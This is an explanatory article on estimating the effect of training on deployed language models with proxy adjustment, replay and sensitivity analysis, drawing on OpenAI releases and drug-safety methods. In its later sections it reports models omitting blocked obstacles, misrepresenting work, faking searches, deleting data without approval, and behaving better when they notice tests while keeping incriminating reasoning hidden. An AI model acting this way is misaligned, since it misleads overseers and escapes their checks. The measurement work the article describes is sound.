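# Estimating how training changes model behaviour when the deployment context is hidden: adjustment with proxy features

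## The problem and the concepts it needs

Proxy adjustment is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a cause from existing records when some of the circumstances that matter were not recorded. The analyst controls for many recorded features that are related to the missing circumstances, hoping that cases with similar recorded features are also similar in what is missing. The method comes from research on medical records. It is also relevant to developers of language models, who face the question with every release of how a change in training affected the model's behaviour in real use.

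A randomized experiment would answer this directly. The developer would randomly send each incoming request to the old or the new model and compare the answers. But developers often haven't run one. The two models served different customers through different products, and the logs only partly record who asked for what and why. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, a program that assigns each query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, comparing logged averages can make the larger model look worse.

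No published study has applied the full method to a deployed language model's behaviour and checked the result against an experiment. The evidence comes from related problems, and some definitions are needed to judge how well it applies to deployed language models.

### The quantity to estimate

A training intervention is a deliberate change in how a developer trains a model, such as new data, a new reward or another round of fine-tuning. A = 1 denotes the changed model and A = 0 the old one. Y denotes the behaviour of interest in a single use of the model. For example, Y = 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 otherwise.

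Every use then has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen if the request went to the new model, and Y(0) is what would happen if the same request went to the old one. Only one of the two ever occurs. The effect of the intervention is the average difference between them,

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over a stated population of uses. Frauen and colleagues use the same notation for decisions throughout the development of language models, from the mix of training data to the choice of evaluation.

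The population needs stating because the average effect depends on it. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) distinguishes the average effect over all units, over treated units, and over untreated units. With language models, these groups would be all uses, the uses that the new model served, and the uses that stayed with the old one. If the intervention works better on some kinds of request than on others, the three averages differ, though all are valid.

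An estimate of training's effect can either hold the deployment context fixed or let it change with the model. The deployment context is everything about a use that can affect what the model does or how someone judges the output, including who asks, why, in which product, and with which instructions and tools. The potential outcomes above hold it fixed, but after a real release it changes too, because people react to the new model. A company that compares flattery before and after a launch therefore sees the combined effect of the new model and the changed context.

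An experiment on image generators shows how large the reaction can be. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image by writing at least ten prompts, and assigned each person at random to DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3, or to DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting of the prompts. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target. The researchers then ran the old prompts, those written for DALL-E 2, through DALL-E 3. This is replay: running a model again on stored inputs. It splits the total gain into two parts:

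- the model effect, which is the new model on old prompts minus the old model on old prompts;
- the prompting effect, which is the new model on new prompts minus the new model on old prompts.

The model effect made up 51% of the gain and the prompting effect 49%. The participants worked on one picture for up to 25 minutes and could earn a cash bonus, so we can't infer from this split how chatbot users behave. But it does mean that a correct estimate of τ can differ widely from the change a company observes after release.

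It also means that adjusting for a prompt is not always safe. A participant's tenth prompt was partly a response to nine earlier images. In a log it would be a post-treatment feature, one that the model may have influenced, and an analyst who compares only uses with similar tenth prompts removes part of the total effect along with the confounding. This risk is much smaller for a user's first message to a model they have never tried.

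### When hidden context matters

The hidden context, U, is the part of the deployment context that the log does not record. A hidden difference between two groups of users does not necessarily spoil the comparison between them. Unlike a patient or a shopper, a stateless language model, which keeps nothing between calls, computes its output only from its weights, its full input and chance. The full input includes the user's message, the product's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, stored memories, retrieved documents and results from tools. A user's age, mood or purpose can change the output only by changing that input.

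Suppose the log holds the full input for every use. Among uses with identical inputs, the two models were given the same task, and other differences between users could not affect the output. Any difference in the outputs beyond chance is therefore due to the model. Chance variation can be considerable. Because the same prompt gave a different picture each time, Jahani and colleagues generated ten pictures per prompt and averaged the scores. More data reduces this random variation but not bias.

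Hidden context becomes a problem when the log records only part of the model's input. By default, the DALL-E 3 API sent each prompt to GPT-4, which rewrote it before it reached the image model, and users did not see this happen. A log of the users' prompts would have missed the text that the image model received. This omission would have mattered because, in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, the rewriting eliminated 58% of the improvement associated with DALL-E 3. Hidden system instructions and memory features leave the same kind of gap in chatbot logs.

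Context also biases the raw comparison when the two groups sent different inputs, even if the log is complete. The analyst can correct for this by comparing responses to matching inputs, or by replaying the stored inputs on both models if both still run. But long prompts seldom recur word for word, so the analyst has to match prompts that are only similar, and hidden differences between them can bias the comparison again.

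A complete input log does not help when the standard for judging the output depends on the user. "This business plan is very strong" is flattery if the plan is weak and accurate if it is strong, and whether it is strong may depend on facts missing from the input. Thumbs-up ratings also depend on the user, since some people are easier to please. In such cases U affects Y directly, without passing through the input. A badly biased judge is a separate problem, which adjusting for context does not fix. Frauen and colleagues describe an automatic judge that favours long answers. With no human labels to correct this bias, judging more examples only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

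### Confounding and the assumptions that remove it

The raw comparison is the difference in average behaviour between the two groups of logged uses, E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]. *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows how this relates to the effect. The raw comparison equals the effect among the uses that the new model served, plus a second term:

E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0].

This term is the selection bias, the difference in flattery there would be between the two groups of uses if the old model had answered all of them. Randomization makes it zero on average. Without randomization it can be any size, and it usually comes from a confounder, a piece of context that influences both which model serves a use and how the use turns out.

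To remove the bias the analyst turns to the logged features X, such as prompt text, account history or product. The central assumption is unconfoundedness given X:

(Y(1), Y(0)) ⫫ A | X.

The assumption is that, among uses with the same logged features, which model served a use is independent of how either model would have behaved on it. Social scientists call this "selection on observables", and statisticians call it "ignorability".

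A second assumption, overlap, requires that every kind of use could have gone to either model. It is usually stated using the propensity score, e(X) = P(A = 1 | X), the probability that a use with features X went to the new model. Overlap holds if e(X) lies strictly between 0 and 1. If unconfoundedness holds given all the features, it also holds given the score alone, a result that *Variance Reduction for Causal Inference* (2021) traces to Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983). An analysis can therefore adjust for one number instead of hundreds of features.

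Under both assumptions the effect follows from quantities in the log:

τ = E{ E[Y | A = 1, X] − E[Y | A = 0, X] }.

The analyst compares the two models within each kind of use and then averages over a common mix of uses. The raw comparison differs only in averaging each model's outcomes over that model's own mix. When there are too many features to sort uses into cells, analysts fit a statistical model of the outcome or weight uses based on their propensity scores. A doubly robust estimator combines the two methods and, given unconfoundedness, is consistent if either the outcome model or the propensity scores are correct.

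The two assumptions are in tension because each added feature makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but less likely that every combination of features occurs under both treatments, as *Active and Passive Causal Inference Learning* (2023) points out. An analyst can at least check overlap by estimating the propensity score, and can drop the regions where one model served nearly all uses. But dropping them changes the population, and *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) warns that the effect in the remaining region may differ meaningfully from the overall effect. Adding a feature can also make the bias worse if the feature is instrument-like, meaning that it predicts which model served the use and affects behaviour in no other way.

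A proxy is a logged feature that carries information about the hidden context, U. If U is "the user wants reassurance", proxies might be the hour of the day, the number of first-person pronouns in the prompt, or whether the request came through a journaling app. Proxy adjustment includes many of these features in X. Residual confounding is the bias that remains because the proxies capture U incompletely.

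### A worked example

In a simple example, the hidden context U is whether the user wants reassurance. The user does in half of all uses (U = 1) and does not in the other half (U = 0). When U = 0, the old model flatters in 10% of answers and the new one in 6%. When U = 1, the rates are 40% and 30%. The new model therefore flatters less in both contexts, by 4 percentage points when U = 0 and by 10 when U = 1, and the true effect is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−10) = −7 percentage points.

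The new model was rolled out to 80% of the uses where people want reassurance and 20% of the rest. Its logged flattery rate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 6 = 25.2%, while the old model's is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16%. The raw difference is +9.2 points, so the intervention looks like a failure. But among the uses that the new model served, the intervention lowered flattery by 8.8 points (0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−4) = −8.8). The old model would have flattered in 34% of those uses, compared with 16% of the uses it did serve. This 18-point difference is selection bias, and adding it to the effect of −8.8 gives the raw difference of +9.2.

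The analyst now has one proxy, W, which matches U in 80% of uses, whichever model served them. A log of 1,000 uses contains four groups. The analyst sees the last two columns and the size of each group, but not how many uses in each group have each value of U.

| Proxy | Model | Uses with U = 1 | Uses with U = 0 | Flattering answers | Flattery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | new | 320 | 20 | 97.2 | 28.6% |
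| W = 1 | old | 80 | 80 | 40 | 25.0% |
| W = 0 | new | 80 | 80 | 28.8 | 18.0% |
| W = 0 | old | 20 | 320 | 40 | 11.8% |

The new model appears 3.6 points worse where W = 1 and 6.2 points worse where W = 0. Each value of the proxy covers half of all uses, so the adjusted estimate is (3.6 + 6.2) / 2 = +4.9 points. The adjustment moves the estimate in the right direction, but its sign is still wrong because the two models' uses differ greatly in U even when W is the same. The table shows that among uses with W = 1, people who want reassurance account for 94% of the new model's uses and half of the old model's.

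Adding proxies improves the estimate if their errors are independent. The same calculation gives +1.6 points for two such proxies, −0.5 for three, −3.3 for five and −6.0 for ten. A single, more accurate proxy that matches U in 90% of uses still gives +0.6. An analyst with either that proxy or the two weaker ones would therefore report that the intervention increased flattery, when it reduced flattery in every context.

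Those figures depend heavily on the proxies' errors being independent. If five proxies always err on the same uses, they are equivalent to one proxy, and the estimate stays at +4.9. In the broader setting simulated in *Propensity score-based estimators with multiple error-prone covariates*, correlated measurement errors also added bias to the estimates. Features extracted from the same short prompt are likely to err together, because when the prompt lacks evidence of the user's purpose, all of them lack it too.

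### Why the logs cannot settle the matter

The analyst could not have found out from this log, at any sample size, that W was not enough. Imagine a second world with no U, where W is the only context that matters, chance alone decides which model serves a use within each value of W, and the flattery rates are those in the last column of the table. Unconfoundedness given W holds in that world, and the true effect is +4.9 points, whereas in the original world it is −7 points. Both worlds produce the same log, with the same number of uses for every combination of proxy, model and outcome, so any test that uses only the log must give the same result in both.

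To tell the two worlds apart, we would need to know how often the old model would have answered with flattery in the 340 uses with W = 1 that went to the new model. That rate is 38% in the original world and 25% in the second, but nobody recorded it because the old model never answered those uses. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* accordingly calls unconfoundedness "fundamentally untestable", and *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) notes that without that assumption the effect is no longer identifiable and no general solution exists.

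The missing information has to come from an experiment on at least some of the uses, from knowledge of how the rollout worked, or from further assumptions. The common fallback is sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. The analyst must then argue that no confounder that strong exists. Analysts have hardly begun to make this argument for language models. Even for the fairly simple case of routing, Frauen and colleagues list as an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for adjustment.

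### When one imperfect proxy reduces the bias

In the worked example, the adjusted estimate fell between the raw comparison and the truth. Epidemiologists long took this for a general rule. According to Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, Greenland suggested in 1980 that adjusting for an imperfect proxy of a binary confounder generally reduces the bias, as long as the proxy is nondifferential, meaning that it has no further connection to the treatment or the outcome once U is given. In the flattery example, this requires W to be right equally often for both models and for both flattering and plain answers.

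The rule went unproven for three decades, and the proof needed an extra condition. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011) showed in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder* that the adjusted estimate lies between the raw and the true values if the treatment and the confounder are both binary, the proxy is nondifferential, U is the only confounder, and U changes the outcome in the same direction under both treatments. The flattery example meets all these conditions. In particular, wanting reassurance raises the flattery rate under both models, from 10% to 40% under the old one and from 6% to 30% under the new one.

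The rule can fail when the direction differs between treatments. Ogburn and VanderWeele constructed a case in which the true risk ratio was 1.246, the raw one was 1.244, and the one adjusted for the proxy was 1.203. They expected such reversals to be rare in epidemiology, but it is less clear that they are rare in training. A developer who finds that a model flatters people who want reassurance more than it flatters others may train against this and overshoot, so that the new model flatters them less than others. This reversal violates the condition that the direction be the same for both models. Ogburn and VanderWeele proved the result without this condition for the effect among the uses that the new model served, which is some reason to prefer that population when a reversal is plausible.

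The condition on the direction of U's influence can be checked even though U is unobserved. Ogburn and VanderWeele thought that the data could refute the condition but never confirm it. Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, proved that the data can do both. If the outcome rises with the proxy under both treatments, or falls under both, then it also moves in a single direction with the hidden confounder under both. In the table above, flattery is more common at W = 1 than at W = 0 for the new model (28.6% against 18.0%) and for the old one (25.0% against 11.8%), so the condition passes the check. The check relies on the rest of the set-up, including the assumption that the proxy is nondifferential, which the analyst still has to take on trust.

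Peña also drew 10,000 random versions of this set-up. The adjusted value fell between the raw and the true one in 94% of them, including most of those that violated the condition about direction. It was typically closer to the raw value than to the true one, and weaker proxies left it closer still. The flattery example is typical, with one proxy removing 4.3 of the 16.2 points of bias. The theorem gives the analyst a one-sided bound. The true value is below +4.9, but the analyst doesn't know how far below, so its sign is unknown.

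Real deployment contexts have more than two values, which weakens the guarantee. According to Ogburn and VanderWeele, Brenner corrected an earlier claim by pointing out that adjusting for an imperfect measure of a confounder with several categories can leave more bias than not adjusting, or reverse the direction of the bias. *On the bias of adjusting for a non-differentially mismeasured discrete confounder* gives further conditions under which adjustment still helps, one set for ordered confounders and another for categorical ones. In every setting the proxy must be nondifferential, meaning that its errors don't depend on the treatment or the outcome, because errors that do can have unpredictable effects. A proxy read from the user's reply to the model's answer would violate this requirement, since the reply depends on the answer. Coarse records add further error, sometimes deliberately.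 Zhang and Lee (2025), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, mention the noise that the 2020 US census added to protect privacy. Usage logs that a company has blurred for the same reason also give an analyst noisy proxies.

Miao and colleagues stress that adjusting for one imperfect proxy cannot completely eliminate the bias, even when every condition holds. Their two-proxy method uses two proxies with different roles to recover the effect under further assumptions.

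## Comparing an old and a new model in real use

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the default ChatGPT model at the time, to respond better to people in distress. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that undesired answers had become 65% to 80% less common in several kinds of sensitive conversation. It gives enough detail to examine how much of the fall training explains.

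### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways. It estimated how often answers in real conversations ("production traffic") fell short of its written guidelines before and after the update. It also ran both versions of the model on fixed sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations and graded the answers automatically. Finally, psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model's answers with those of GPT-4o, an older model.

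| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired answers, production traffic | Acceptable answers on test set, August and October versions | Fall in undesired answers relative to GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

Only the production figures describe real use. The clinicians' figures have a different baseline, so we can't use them to measure what the October update did. The clinicians also agreed on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

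The test sets isolate the difference between the two versions better, because both answered the same prompts. On the psychosis and mania set, undesired answers fell from 73% to 8%, a fall of 89%. They fell by 61% on the self-harm set and 94% on the emotional reliance set. Two of these three falls are larger than those in production traffic, and the way OpenAI chose the prompts may be part of the reason. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Such a set favours the new model, because it has many prompts on which earlier models fail and few on which only the new model fails. The result also depends on which set is used, since unsafe answers fell by only 47% and 44% on two other self-harm sets in the addendum.

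Differences this large on identical prompts are good evidence that the update improved the model's answers, but much weaker evidence about how much it improved them in real use.

### Other explanations for the fall

The production estimate appears to be a raw comparison of two periods. OpenAI gives no counts or margins of error and does not say whether it adjusted for differences between the conversations. Several other things were changing over the same time.

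One change between the two periods was in how ChatGPT routed messages. In early September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models within the next month. By 28 September, the company was testing a system that could switch models for individual messages on emotional topics, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). If OpenAI counted only the default model's answers, routing may have removed some of the hardest messages from the later period. If it counted all of ChatGPT's answers, a different model wrote some of the later ones. Either could lower the rate of undesired answers even if the default model had not changed. OpenAI also redirected sensitive conversations that had begun with other models, which could have added hard cases to the later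 count and raised the rate.

OpenAI was also changing the product, expanding access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks. For self-harm, it attributes the 65% fall to "additional safeguards and the improved model" rather than to training alone. The mix of users may also have shifted, because mid-August, unlike October, falls in the school holidays in many countries, and because OpenAI was introducing parental controls.

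These conversations are also hard to measure because they are so rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector finds all of these messages and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest, about half of the flagged messages are false alarms. If the model answers 20% of the real cases badly and none of the false alarms, the measured failure rate is 10%. If the detector later flags three in 10,000 ordinary messages, the measured rate drops to 5%, although the model is the same. OpenAI warns that its definitions and tools evolve and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It does not say whether it kept its definitions and tools fixed for this comparison.

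For a fall as large as 65%, a change in routing or measurement is a more plausible explanation than a change in users. Suppose conversations are either acute or mild, and the old model fails only in acute ones. For a change in the mix to produce the whole fall, the acute share would have to drop by 65%, for example from 30% to about 10%. If the old model sometimes fails in mild conversations too, the share would have to drop even further. ChatGPT's users are unlikely to have changed that much in two months, but a router that diverts acute messages or a detector that flags more mild ones could have this effect overnight. A developer defending such an estimate should therefore start with its records of routing and measurement.

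Misbehaviour rates also drift while a model stays in service. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models. Rates varied more between models only among the categories with the largest variation. The researchers do not attribute the drift to a particular cause, and caution that system prompt updates and other adjustments confound the analysis. Developers can still use the drift as a benchmark. If rates differ as much between two periods under the same model as they do before and after a release, the before-and-after difference is weak evidence that training had an effect.

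### When the instructions change with the model

In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In two of OpenAI's tests, they failed more often than earlier models to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions that the company added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

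To see what a raw comparison inside Codex would find, suppose the omission rates were as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 10% | 16% |
| New instructions | 6% | 8% |

Training raised the rate of omitted obstacles by 6 percentage points under the old instructions and by 2 points under the new ones, but the new instructions lowered the rate by more than training raised it. If every user received the new model and the new instructions together, the logs would contain only the 10% for the old model with the old instructions and the 8% for the new model with the new ones. The new model would then seem to omit obstacles slightly less often.

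In this example, the developer knows exactly which instructions accompanied each use, but cannot adjust for them because there is no overlap between the models: each set of instructions went with only one model. More proxies would not help, because the instructions are already known. The developer has to introduce the new model and the new instructions at different times or for different users, or run the missing combinations itself.

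OpenAI ran all four combinations for an earlier release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated workplace tasks, with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions on when the agent must ask for the user's approval. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak.

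| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | −15.4 points |
| With confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | −5.0 points |

The new model's advantage is three times as large without the policy as with it. Users get the policy by default, so the 5-point difference is more relevant to them. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy to GPT-6 Astra with it would give a difference of 15.8 points, but the old model could have achieved most of that gain through instructions. Even the correct comparisons measure the combined effect of multiple training changes.

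The same caution applies to OpenAI's deception tests, which it ran without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception. In the coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning effort. The ratio may be quite different in Codex, where those instructions are present.

### Replaying stored conversations

Replay removes differences in user mix by giving both models the same stored inputs. Williams and colleagues call their version "deployment simulation" and use it to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. It has five steps:

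1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions counts each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecast.
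5. After the release, the same grader counts the same behaviours in real traffic, and the researchers check the forecast.

OpenAI publishes some of these forecasts. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, it used conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, even without the product's other safeguards.

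Estimating the effect of training requires replaying the old model as well as the new one. The old model's logged answers came from the live product, while the new model's answers come from a simulation, so comparing them would include any effect of the simulation. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex and replayed them with both the new model and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for GPT-6 Astra, a fall of 53%. If the flags are independent, counts this small are compatible with a true fall of anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The share of tasks flagged for milder misbehaviour fell from 19.5% to 13.6%, though GPT-6 Astra searched for credentials more often.

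This estimate still does not separate the effect of training from the effect of instructions, because OpenAI ran each model with its own system prompt. It also covers only the ways people used earlier models, and the effect may differ among the users and tasks that the new release attracts.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the rates observed later. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Test sets of deliberately difficult prompts, the same kind that OpenAI used for its 2025 update, gave the correct direction in 7 of the 13. For GPT-5.4 alone, however, replay did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

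Comparing a forecast with the actual rate of a behaviour after a release is a demanding test, but unlike a randomized experiment, it doesn't isolate the effect of training. New users and instructions also affect the rate, so a forecast could miss it and still be right about the effect of training, or match it because two errors cancelled out.

### What replay misses

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Since the model and the prompts were the same, any systematic difference from production had to come from the simulated conditions. These conditions accounted for most of the largest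 errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the production software, and they have since addressed it.

Developers can test whether a log is complete by rerunning the old model on its stored prompts and comparing the new answers with those it gave in real use. If they differ systematically, something that shaped the original answers, such as a stored memory, is missing from the log or the simulation.

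Complete logs are harder to get when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools' responses, and gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. They then asked another model to pick the real transcript from a pair. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

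That result comes from tasks for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. The researchers' ChatGPT data also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. So replay works best for the uses with the most complete records, and the people in those records may not be typical users.

Another limitation is that the old model wrote half of every stored conversation. If it encouraged a user's delusion for twenty turns, the new model in replay answers only the twenty-first message, though it might have taken the conversation in a different direction at the second. Replay therefore measures how well the new model recovers from the old one's mistakes, and misses any benefit from avoiding them. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But those forecasts cover ChatGPT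 traffic in general, and may not apply well to the long conversations with distressed users that OpenAI tested separately in 2025.

Replay also cannot show how the user would have reacted. A developer can grade a replayed answer, but cannot learn whether the person would have given it a thumbs-up, stopped using the product or called a helpline.

### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Replay uses real conversations to reduce this problem, and for GPT-5.2 it did. When Williams and colleagues had the model classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

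Newer models replayed on agentic tasks show a larger gap. In the Codex replay, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The difference between the two replayed models matters most when estimating an effect, because it could make the more aware model look better than it is. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags.

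A rough sensitivity analysis supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra showed awareness in about 5,200 of the tasks. To cancel its advantage, it would have had to suppress 39 further severe actions in those tasks, a rate more than five times GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate. That seems unlikely if written reasoning reveals most of the awareness. But OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the model often noticed the test without mentioning it in its reasoning, neither calculation would detect the bias.

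OpenAI puts more weight on a different check, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to pick the real transcript from a pair. It chose GPT-6 Astra's replayed transcript 42.6% of the time, which suggests the simulation is fairly realistic, but GPT-6 Astra may notice clues that an older model overlooks. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found test awareness in 41% to 51% of GPT-6 Astra's samples in its own scenarios, depending on reasoning effort. Partly for this reason, it considered the model's low rates of misbehaviour in those scenarios weak evidence about the model's alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

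### Features that could serve as proxies

Logs of real use avoid the problem of simulated conditions and include users' reactions. They may also be the only option once a company has retired the old model. Researchers outside the company can replay public conversations instead, but the resulting forecasts are less accurate. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI data.

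An analyst who relies on logs has to adjust for context. Frauen and colleagues say that logs may contain context such as prompt text, conversation history, retrieved documents, user metadata and model versions. For sensitive conversations and coding agents, a developer could record more specific features.

| Logged feature | What it might reveal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, wording and length of the first message | The user's purpose, expertise or distress | Short messages reveal little |
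| Distress score for the first message, from a fixed detector | How acute the situation is | It may err on the same messages as other text features |
| The account's use before the update | Lasting needs, skill or attachment to the model | New accounts have no history |
| Known or predicted age group | Vulnerability, and which safety rules apply | The prediction may be wrong or change over time |
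| Product and subscription plan | Whether the use is private or professional | It may be instrument-like |
| Local hour, weekday and country | Work, school or isolation at night | Each is a weak clue |
| Model requested and model that answered | Whether a router judged the message sensitive | The routing rules may change at release |
| Versions of the instructions and safeguards | Other changes to the product | They may change on the same day as the model |
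| Available tools, files and memories | Inputs missing from the text log | A list of names omits their contents |

Some of these directly record the company's decisions. For OpenAI's 2025 update, the routing record and safeguard versions would show whether other changes coincided with the new model. If the changes coincided completely, the analyst would know about the confounding but could not adjust for it.

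The user's state of mind is harder to measure, so the analyst needs proxies for it. The first message, the account's earlier use and the time of day are a promising combination because they come from different sources, so their errors are more likely to be independent. The analyst should take them from before the new model's first answer, since anything later may be a post-treatment feature.

Privacy protection can remove some of the best candidate proxy features. Williams and colleagues used conversations from which OpenAI had removed account-linked identifiers, so they could not link a conversation to the same person's earlier use. A developer could compute a few coarse features, such as the number of sensitive conversations in the previous month, before deleting the identifiers. That would preserve part of the account history, though with more measurement error and some remaining privacy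 risk.

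## Medical records, where the method was developed

Doctors tend to give a painkiller that is gentler on the stomach to patients prone to stomach bleeding, so the people who take it are at higher risk of bleeding before they start. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. It can make a protective drug look useless or even harmful, much as the rollout in the flattery example made a successful change in training look like a failure.

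Researchers often study drugs using insurance claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. Claims cover large numbers of ordinary patients and list their diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. They seldom include disease severity, laboratory results or whether the patient smokes. Doctors know much of this when they choose a drug, so it is hidden context, like a chatbot user's purpose.

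The bills contain indirect evidence of these hidden facts. Wyss, Yanover and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies*, note that prescriptions for donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, can serve as a proxy for cognitive impairment, which claims often don't record. Rassen, Glynn and colleagues (2011), in *Covariate Selection in High-Dimensional Propensity Score Analyses of Treatment Effects*, suggest that frailty, which is also hard to measure, might be revealed by bills for oxygen canisters or skilled nursing care, or by the absence of prescriptions for statins and other preventive drugs.

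Any single trace is unreliable. A donepezil prescription appears only if the patient went to a doctor, the doctor recognised the problem and chose that drug, and the patient paid for it. Its absence may be due to poverty or a hurried appointment rather than a sound memory. Schneeweiss, Rassen and colleagues (2009), in *High-dimensional propensity score adjustment in studies of treatment effects*, argued that many such proxies are more likely to capture the hidden context than a few, and that the analyst does not need to know exactly what each one stands for. Old age, for instance, is associated with frailty, cognitive decline and other illnesses, so adjusting for it removes some of the bias from all of them.

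### The high-dimensional propensity score

Schneeweiss and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, the high-dimensional propensity score, which became the most widely used tool of its kind in drug research. With their standard settings, it works as follows:

1. The researchers choose patients who are starting one of two treatments, and collect their records from a fixed period before the start, often 6 or 12 months. Because every feature predates the treatment, none can be a post-treatment feature.
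2. They sort the records into types, such as hospital diagnoses, office procedures and pharmacy bills, and remove codes that obviously predict the treatment but not the outcome.
3. From each of eight types of record, the algorithm takes the 200 most common codes. It turns each code into as many as three yes-or-no features: whether the code appears at all, whether it appears at least the median number of times, and whether it reaches the 75th percentile. This gives up to 8 × 200 × 3 = 4,800 candidate features.
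4. It ranks the candidates by how much bias each could cause.
5. It keeps the top 500 and adds age, sex, race, calendar year and any features that the researchers chose themselves.
6. A logistic regression on all these features estimates each patient's propensity score.
7. The researchers compare outcomes between patients with similar scores. The 2009 study sorted patients into ten groups by score, but matching or weighting also works.
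8. They check whether the adjusted groups are alike on the recorded features.

The ranking in step 4 uses a formula that Bross published in 1966:

Bias = [p₁(RR − 1) + 1] / [p₀(RR − 1) + 1].

Here p₁ is the share of patients on the first treatment who have the feature, p₀ is the same share for the second treatment, and RR is the risk of the outcome among patients with the feature divided by the risk among those without it. The result is the relative risk that this feature alone would produce if the two treatments had identical effects.

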